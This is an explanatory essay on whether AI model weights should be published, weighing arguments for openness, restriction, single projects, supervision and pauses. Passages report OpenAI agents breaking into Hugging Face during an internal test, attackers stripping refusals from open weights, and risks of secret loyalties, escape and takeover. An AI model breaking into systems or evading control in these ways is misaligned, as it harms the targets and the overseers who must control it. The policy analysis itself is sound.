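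People who expect limited AI think ordinary commercial caution already provides some protection. If a company told a robot to fetch paper clips as fast as possible and it stole them, the company would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. Organisations are also slow to adopt the AI that is available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Mistakes in testing slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

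They prefer a policy of *resilience* to one of nonproliferation. Resilience means strengthening society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Most of the measures they list, such as better early warning, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. Open release belongs to a smaller group of measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

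People who expect limited AI favour open release partly because they doubt the value of the safeguards it gives up. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords. An email filter, a browser or a trained employee has a better chance of detecting the theft. If the useful defences are outside the model, a developer gives up less protection by publishing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the techniques are widely known and costs keep falling. Nonproliferation also leaves many users dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

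### Which premises support openness

It is tempting to summarise this as "AI will spread slowly, so release is safe". Kapoor and Narayanan reject that summary in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay answering the journalist Derek Thompson. They explain that slow adoption supports their forecast for jobs. Their position on misuse depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability, once widely available, helps attackers or defenders more. The premises do different jobs:

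| Premise | What it supports | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Gradual effects on work and growth | The economy changes sooner, but an attacker's options stay the same |
| Safeguards inside a model stop few determined attackers | Publishing weights gives up little protection | Closed models are much safer than open ones |
| Wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers | Release does not increase harm from misuse | Release adds to the harm |
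| Restriction delays a capability by months at most | Society has to prepare for wide access anyway | Restriction could hold a danger back for years |
| People can stop capable systems from gaining power | Loss of control is unlikely | Release could spread systems that nobody can control |
| Concentrated control is a serious danger | Openness has a benefit beyond convenience | Restriction costs less |

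Slow adoption may weaken the case for open release, because many defenders are organisations, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly, while criminals can use a new model at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended, and call for money and expert help to protect them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that the balance favours defenders comes from older software tools. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download them, but they have become mainly defensive tools because developers use them on their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the early internet completely upset the balance for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders eventually caught up, but that is little guide to how much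 harm a bad transition could do if attackers used a biological virus instead of crashing websites.

The premise about months is compatible with some restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they oppose trying to keep capabilities out of circulation permanently. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, whereas a government trying to contain AI would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

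Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on a value judgement. They distrust calculations like the release inequality because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They think a liberal state should avoid limiting people's freedom when the evidence leaves room for reasonable disagreement. Someone could accept all their factual premises and still favour restriction, on the ground that developers should have to show that release is safe when the risk is so uncertain.

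### The restatement of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor tried early on to separate their view from doubts about the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that readers who had adopted the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Because the thesis is about slow effects, the weakness or strength of a single model should do little to support or undermine it.

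In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explicitly separate AI's capabilities from its effects on society. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between capability and effect. They take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to ask how to make the trials faster too.

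In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended open release as a way to promote competition and defence. The 2026 essay shifts the emphasis by treating wide access to highly capable models as something to expect, and therefore as a reason to prepare defences beyond nonproliferation and training models to behave well. This expectation gives even people who would prefer that nobody published the weights a reason to pursue resilience, but it is not by itself a reason to publish them.

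### Whether slow effects need a technical limit

The economic part of the argument does not depend on a technical limit. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the delays they describe come after the methods are developed. Their confidence about control is less secure because it depends on a relative limit on capability. They reason that control is manageable if AI systems do not become much more capable than people working with AI's help. They concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Marcus's account of the Riemann proof is consistent with their view for now, because a human and a model together achieved what he thinks the model could not have done alone.

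The break-in at Hugging Face fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. They expect AI systems to earn access to important decisions by performing well on lesser ones, but Hugging Face had given OpenAI's agents no such access. A system that can break into computers can acquire some power without anyone adopting it, so resilience has to include defences against AI agents as well as criminals.

The strongest objections about pace come from people who expect AI to speed up its own research. The AI Futures Project disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the outside world imposes strict speed limits. AI research is a particularly difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a laboratory can use its own models immediately, without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning because he thinks the methods behind it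 should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If he is right, very capable systems could arrive before society has built the defences that resilience requires.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the possibility of a runaway loop seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They reply that AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, which they say include research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is good evidence that the agents could not yet do the whole job, but weaker evidence against a runaway loop, because some of the work of improving AI is easy to check. For example, an agent that cannot judge which research question is worth asking can still measure whether a change makes training cheaper.

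A faster loop would not necessarily favour restriction. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policies may be right anyway, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if adversaries were gaining powerful new weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI does not develop as they expect. A government that changed course could stop only future releases, so their advice works only if the warning signs appear before someone publishes a model that could substantially improve its successors.

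## Why people who expect very powerful AI favour restriction

People who expect very powerful AI doubt that a government could change course in time. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI models will keep becoming more capable.
2. At some level of capability, a model could help a few people cause mass harm, or could escape human control.
3. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
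4. Nobody can take back weights once they are public.
5. Developers should therefore stop publishing weights before models reach that level.

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is permanent, or that safeguards on open weights can be removed cheaply. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes both points. Modifying a model also costs far less than building one. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that Meta used $1.7 million to $3.4 million of computing to train its largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could then run for a few cents per prompt.

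The forecasts in the first two steps are more controversial, and so is the word "before" in the last one. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Häggström (2026) calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, not for limits on open weights, but the reasoning about timing applies to both. Nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop, so people will stop either too early or too late, and Häggström would much rather stop too early. A developer who reasons this way about weights will withhold some models that would have been harmless.

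Häggström also describes critics who think AI is dangerous because it is too limited. They worry about biased loan decisions and invented facts, and many of them also want far-reaching regulation. But these worries give little reason to keep weights private, since a model that produces biased loan decisions is just as biased when people can only use it through a company's interface.

### Bostrom's short run and long run

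The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and careful case for closing AI development later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific findings promptly. He thought nearly any increase in openness would do good in the short run. More people could use existing techniques at little cost, and he expected the economic gains to outweigh harms such as surveillance and lost jobs.

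His long run begins when developers approach superintelligence. A safety mechanism might take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can wait that long and stay ahead. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, nobody has a long lead, and a developer that pauses loses first place to a less careful rival. A developer could also lose first place by using a safe version of its system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

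More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each team independently had a 5% chance of doing so (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that at least one would do so would be 14% with three teams and 92% with fifty.

This argument applies less directly to weights than to methods, since weights alone do not let anyone train a successor. It becomes much stronger if the model can do AI research, because anyone who copies the weights can use the model for that research. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have an additional reason to restrict weights.

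Bostrom's other long-run worry applies to weights as they are. He imagines that biotechnology makes a destructive microorganism cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more people who can make it independently, the more likely someone is to release it, perhaps by accident or during a war. He also responds to the hope, which LeCun shares, that many AI systems would keep one another in check. He argues that systems built from the same published design may all have the same flaw.

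Bostrom suggests that a project could start open and close when the critical time approaches, since anything published early would have spread by then anyway. But he argues that this would undermine one of the main reasons for openness, which is to stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI. A developer who keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share those benefits.

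People who accept Bostrom's forecast may still differ over how soon they want superintelligence, depending on their values. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people now alive has a reason to want it soon, in case it can greatly extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to accept delay in exchange for a lower risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks, though, that openness would change the speed of progress only modestly. When his paper appeared, not everyone who worried about AI safety shared his conclusions. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that they disagreed about openness and that many people feared a concentration of power over advanced AI.

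### A line that moves

Seger and colleagues applied the argument to model weights in 2023. They concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They deliberately wrote of highly capable models instead of frontier models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no longer at the frontier once a better one exists, but it is no less dangerous. This reasoning conflicts with a pure test of marginal risk, which a model would usually pass if it added little to those already available.

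Seger and colleagues expected that society might later become able to withstand a model that was once too dangerous to release. More capable models would therefore become acceptable to release as defences improved, and restriction would only delay their release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept such delays for testing, so the disagreement is partly about how long a delay can last and how much defenders would achieve in that time.

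Seger and colleagues doubted that openness would help defenders as much with AI as it has with ordinary software. They drew on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on what determines whether publication favours attack or defence.

| Consideration | Flaw in ordinary software | Flaw or dangerous ability in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Often, because such flaws are easy to find | Less often, so publication tells them more |
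| Can defenders repair it? | Usually, and completely | Slowly, and often only in part |
| Does the repair reach users? | Yes, through automatic updates | Not reliably, and some users prefer the old version |

Users may prefer the old version because a safety update often removes an ability. Someone who wants an image generator to produce nude art has no reason to install an update that prevents it.

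The comparison is more convincing for flaws in a model than for a model's use against other targets. A programmer who uses an open model to find a flaw in a web browser can fix the browser in the usual way, which is the kind of defence Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary between models and uses. Zhang adds that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must cover every route, and that experts in early polling leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

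The forecast behind the 2023 paper has held up fairly well. Seger and colleagues cited Anthropic's expectation that AI's effect on biological misuse, probably small at the time, could become serious within two to three years. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The classification means that OpenAI was no longer willing to rule out that someone could make a weapon with ChatGPT Agent, though it does not prove that anyone could.

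### Amodei's condition

Dario Amodei, who is often described as an opponent of open models, wrote in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. That same month, Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the industry letter defending open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

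He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says that open weights are irrelevant to this danger and that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious *alignment* problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because developers have little control over them after release. But he says banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

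Amodei asks for three measures:

- Democracies should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

He would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

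Amodei wants open models to circulate freely below some level of capability, and above it he wants the decision to release them to depend on tests. LeCun objects to the burden of testing, but he could otherwise accept the same rule and expect it to block no releases. They would then agree about what to do with a dangerous model but disagree about which models are dangerous.

A rule that treats open and closed models alike may still restrict open ones more, because only the publisher of an open model has to show that it stays safe after strangers have modified it. The rule's effect also depends heavily on what regulators do when test results are unclear, which Amodei's call for testing does not specify. If they stop only models that tests have shown to be dangerous, they will let many uncertain ones through, whereas very few capable open models will pass if they demand proof of safety, because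 current tests cannot provide it.

Amodei disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. But testing a model can measure only how much it would help an attacker, because how fast a country can develop and distribute a vaccine depends on its laboratories, factories and clinics.

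### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied a conditional rule of this kind in 2025, while preparing gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published model refused harmful requests.

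The researchers instead took the role of an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, which barely affected its abilities, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in the two fields. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High capability, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

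In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any attack on a simulated network without hints, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles.

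Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the modified model did not reach High capability, and the company published the weights. Mowshowitz, who thinks such releases are inherently dangerous, complained in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures".

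The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other models the same extra training. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. For instance, its cybersecurity training contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and better supporting tools might have improved its scores. The researchers had also roughly halved several sets of biology data in the model's original training, with no clear effect on its biological ability. Removing dangerous knowledge in advance was therefore not an easy substitute for lasting safeguards.

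METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed the experiments before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not disclose them, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is following a policy that depends on those thresholds.

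METR also pointed out that the experiments covered only attackers with limited resources. A biology start-up might spend more to retrain the model for legitimate purposes, then publish an improved version that others could misuse. Since gpt-oss will stay in circulation, the test would have had to cover everything people might do with it in later years, including with training methods that did not exist in 2025.

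The researchers did not take their result to justify future releases. They also worried that many small steps could add up to a dangerous one, and warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. They hoped for training methods that would make a model resist harmful modification. Amodei is also interested in such methods, and cites research on *modular training* by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. If such a method worked reliably, the third step of the argument would no longer hold, and someone could expect very powerful AI and still favour open release.

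### Theft and misuse of closed models

Keeping weights private achieves little if attackers can steal them or get the same help through the developer's own interface. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because the files are small enough to copy and share. Wallace and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. If attackers can already get that much from o3, a weaker open model gives them little that is new.

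How much this weakens the case for restriction depends on the size of the expected harm. In the worked example of the release inequality, the benefits of release added up to 15. Suppose someone expects release to cause a harm of 100 if attackers have no other way to get the model. That person should favour release only if attackers have more than an 85% chance of getting it anyway, because release then adds less than 15 in expected harm. Someone who expects a harm of 20 should favour release if that chance is above 25%. Commey's illustrative figure for a sophisticated attacker after a year of restriction was 61%, which is high enough for the second person to favour release but too low for the first.

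Theft also gives fewer people access to the model than publication does. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards may lose access when the developer notices. Restriction is therefore much better at stopping amateurs than at stopping states. It addresses the fear that a lone attacker will cause an epidemic, but does almost nothing about Amodei's main fear.

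The objection does show that people who accept the argument cannot treat every closed model as safe. A dangerous enough model is still risky if millions of customers can use it through an interface. In line with this reasoning, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

### Safety research without open weights

Open weights let independent researchers study models that companies would otherwise examine alone. Bostrom thought this could matter more for safety than for capability. Developers soon find out if their system does not work, but they can deceive themselves about its safety for much longer. Safety research therefore gains more from outsiders who do not share their assumptions. He wanted laboratories to share safety techniques freely and to let outsiders work on safety wherever this would not reveal too much else.

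How much access researchers need depends on the work. Seger and colleagues explain that researchers can often measure a model's behaviour by sending it questions through an interface. Research on changing that behaviour usually requires further training, which a developer could allow on its own servers. *Interpretability* research, which examines a model's internal calculations, needs nearly complete access. In 2023 its methods did not yet work on the largest models, so publishing those models would have helped this research less than one might expect, though publishing helps more as the methods improve.

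Seger and colleagues propose several alternatives to open release. Developers could give vetted researchers the weights or a more flexible interface, pay members of the public who report dangerous behaviour, or release a model in stages and watch how people use it. Staged release would also help developers decide whether to publish the weights. If they have to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is good evidence that people would misuse an open version, since they could remove those safeguards.

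These substitutes depend on the developer's cooperation. METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiments under a nondisclosure agreement, had to limit its recommendations to those OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, although METR says its conclusions did not change. Researchers who have downloaded a model need no such permission. Seger and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that governments consider compulsory audits, so that a company could not choose a friendly auditor.

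## Why people who expect very powerful AI disagree about central control

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has the model. Anyone who expects AI to become capable enough to help a lone attacker start an epidemic should also expect it to help a small group seize a government. A high capability ceiling therefore makes both spreading AI and concentrating it more dangerous. In the release inequality, K rises along with p and L.

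An invented example shows why the ceiling on AI capability does not alone determine how many projects there should be. Suppose a single project carries a 6% chance that its leaders seize power permanently and a 2% chance of a catastrophe through haste or theft. With five rival projects, the chance of a seizure falls to 2%, but the chance of a catastrophe rises to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, five projects are slightly safer, with a total risk of 7% compared with 8% for one. If AI is twice as dangerous in both ways, the totals are 14% and 16%, so five projects are still safer. But someone who trusts the single project's leaders more, and puts the chance of a seizure at 4% instead of 6%, gets a total of 6% and prefers one project. A higher ceiling would change the choice only if it increased one danger by a larger factor than the other.

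Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes how people with the same alarming forecast reach very different conclusions. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says that people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution naturally want all of humanity to share it. Others think superintelligence capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away, and he would expect them to be horrified that companies are still racing to build it. Yet many people at the leading laboratories share that fear and conclude that they should build it first.

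### A single project

Supporters of a single project argue that developers racing one another have little time for safety work, and that a merged project would have no domestic rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became the best-known advocate of such a project in the United States with a series of essays in 2024. According to *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a limit on how many machines it could run. That plan makes sense only if the winner can be trusted with the advantage. Buterin thinks it could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization, and prefers limits that bind everyone equally.

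An AGI project that several governments ran together might be harder for any one of them to abuse. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explores how desirable a joint project would be and what its best feasible version might look like.

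Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, examines how a merger of Western developers would change racing, the concentration of power, and security against theft.

A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow them down, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

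The effect of a merger on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power in a single project might speed up American development and lengthen the American lead, which could leave more time for safety later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause.

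Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the American government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. And there would be no outside experts with comparable systems to check whether someone had given its models a *secret loyalty*, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Forethought worries that this would make a coup easier, and that a government that took power with very advanced AI might never lose it.

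A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before the defences were ready. Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to keep model weights away from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have even more reason to attempt one.

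Forethought's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that a large enough risk of AI takeover or of world-ending technologies spreading could outweigh its worries about concentrated power. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% could therefore accept all of Forethought's reasoning about coups and still prefer a single project. Forethought would also reconsider if the government could not secure several projects, or if someone found a reliable way to make a single project share its systems and resist a coup.

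Some people favour shaping a single project early because they think a merger is inevitable, but Forethought disagrees. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. A leader could still pull away by using AI to speed up its own research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This is much narrower than open release, but it also shares weights to limit centralization, among developers with the computing power to build successors.

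Private companies could also run the race to a safe lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wants to keep open a strategy he calls Plan C. As Buterin summarises it, companies that care about safety extend their lead over those that don't and stop just before their systems become dangerously superintelligent. They then work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Plan C needs no merger, but if only one careful company is left at the end, the public would have to trust it almost as much as a state project and would have less legal power over it.

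### A few companies under supervision

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours keeping several AI developers and putting them under a supervisor. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he says that AGI is "probably only a few short years away" and proposes an American standards body for frontier models. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency.

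The standards body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks. At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write tests that developers had not seen. If risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

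Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants a U.S.-led global watchdog to apply the same tests to open and closed models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control, and that the laboratories' own future closed models would be dangerous too. He wants independent experts to hold a majority on the watchdog's board, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

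Hassabis was responding partly to the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, which the company negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules. The episode showed that a state can take considerable control of frontier AI without merging or owning the companies. Amodei prefers a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, so the two men differ mainly over who should hold the authority.

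One example suggests why someone might want a few companies to stay ahead in AI. In early December, three American government agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and major technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for, and that the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives these companies time to warn others, but it helps only if they choose to.

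This response works only if supervision is effective, and Hassabis's plan has some gaps. For example, a test before release comes too late to prevent harm done inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. His plan encourages developers to maintain strong internal security but doesn't require it, and the formal test applies to release.

Another difficulty is that new open models with older but still dangerous abilities could escape testing as the standards body raises its benchmarks. The body could prevent this by fixing some thresholds permanently, or at least until defences improve. Seger and colleagues avoided the difficulty by writing about highly capable models instead of frontier ones.

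Enforcement is even harder abroad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomes the plan in his newsletter as a sign of emerging agreement within the industry. But he also observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a few companies whose models someone can monitor, and that publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 breaks this assumption. An American regulator can stop a domestic company from selling a Chinese open model, but it cannot remove the model from circulation.

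People who want supervision do not necessarily oppose open models in general. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wanted to open-source every model that does not carry severe risks, according to the record at openparliament.ca. For the rest, he wanted a framework for knowing who can train them, because publishing ever more powerful models indefinitely could make the world unstable.

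### Spreading control and strengthening defence

Buterin expects AI to become very powerful but does not want to rely on a trusted central authority. He proposes defensive acceleration, or *d/acc*, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and choosing ones they can use without giving such an authority more power.

The two aims depend on each other. Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects general conflict, followed by rule by the strongest. Someone may also offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Spreading powerful AI without improving defences could therefore produce the dictatorship its supporters want to avoid.

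He illustrates the approach with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and similar methods have stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update pocket devices that detect it in the air, and open instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive. That is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, so nobody has to order a lockdown or decide who may use AI.

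Buterin treats the offence-defence balance, which most people in the debate see as a fact to discover, as something to change. His position therefore depends less on optimism about today's defences. But someone has to build the air filters and detectors before an attack comes, and publishing a dangerous model doesn't help build them any faster.

Buterin's distrust of central authority comes partly from Covid. He points out that research funded by several large governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. He also thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. If he is right, a state project would put the most dangerous systems under military control.

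Open-weight models fit this view because they let people defend themselves without a company's permission. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the industry's July 2026 letter supporting them, which similarly warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Avoiding dependence on a few suppliers is a good reason to have several models, but it does not show that any particular model helps defenders more than attackers.

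Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his plan would work if strong AI were fifty years away, but not if AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three. He found this the most compelling objection and offered two ways to gain time, one of which is legal liability. It could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If an AI hijacked a company's servers to attack a power grid, the company might have to pay for some of the damage, so companies would have a strong reason to secure their servers.

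If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless they receive three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The system would not cover consumer devices.

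Buterin distrusts central power, yet this measure would create a very strong form of it. Unlike in Aschenbrenner's plan, the signatories could stop everyone's machines but could not use them. They could still abuse the threat of a shutdown, and Buterin considers the measure a stopgap. He thinks a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so the pause would have to last long enough for people to build defences.

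By November 2026 Buterin was applying the same principle to companies. He objects that Plan C fails a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Careful companies that race because they trust themselves cannot expect others to hold back, since the others may trust themselves just as much. He considers Plan C functionally the same as an openly nationalist race for dominance, however good the intentions behind it. A supporter could reply that good intentions make a large practical difference when only one developer would use the extra months for safety, so the disagreement again depends on trust in whoever is ahead.

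### Slowing or stopping the frontier

The question of who should control superintelligence doesn't arise if nobody builds it. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Altman said the incident had led OpenAI to pause its own model training.

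A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

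Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording helped, since people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that one was necessary or even likely.

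Nate Soares, also of MIRI, found the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubts that security measures can contain a self-improving superintelligence. Someone who shares that doubt would expect Hassabis's tests to offer little protection, because no supervisor could make such a system safe in time.

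In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The same month, a group of state lawmakers responsible for frontier AI safety laws asked the laboratories to coordinate among themselves. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinating the pace of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Voluntary coordination could start sooner than a law, but any company could abandon it.

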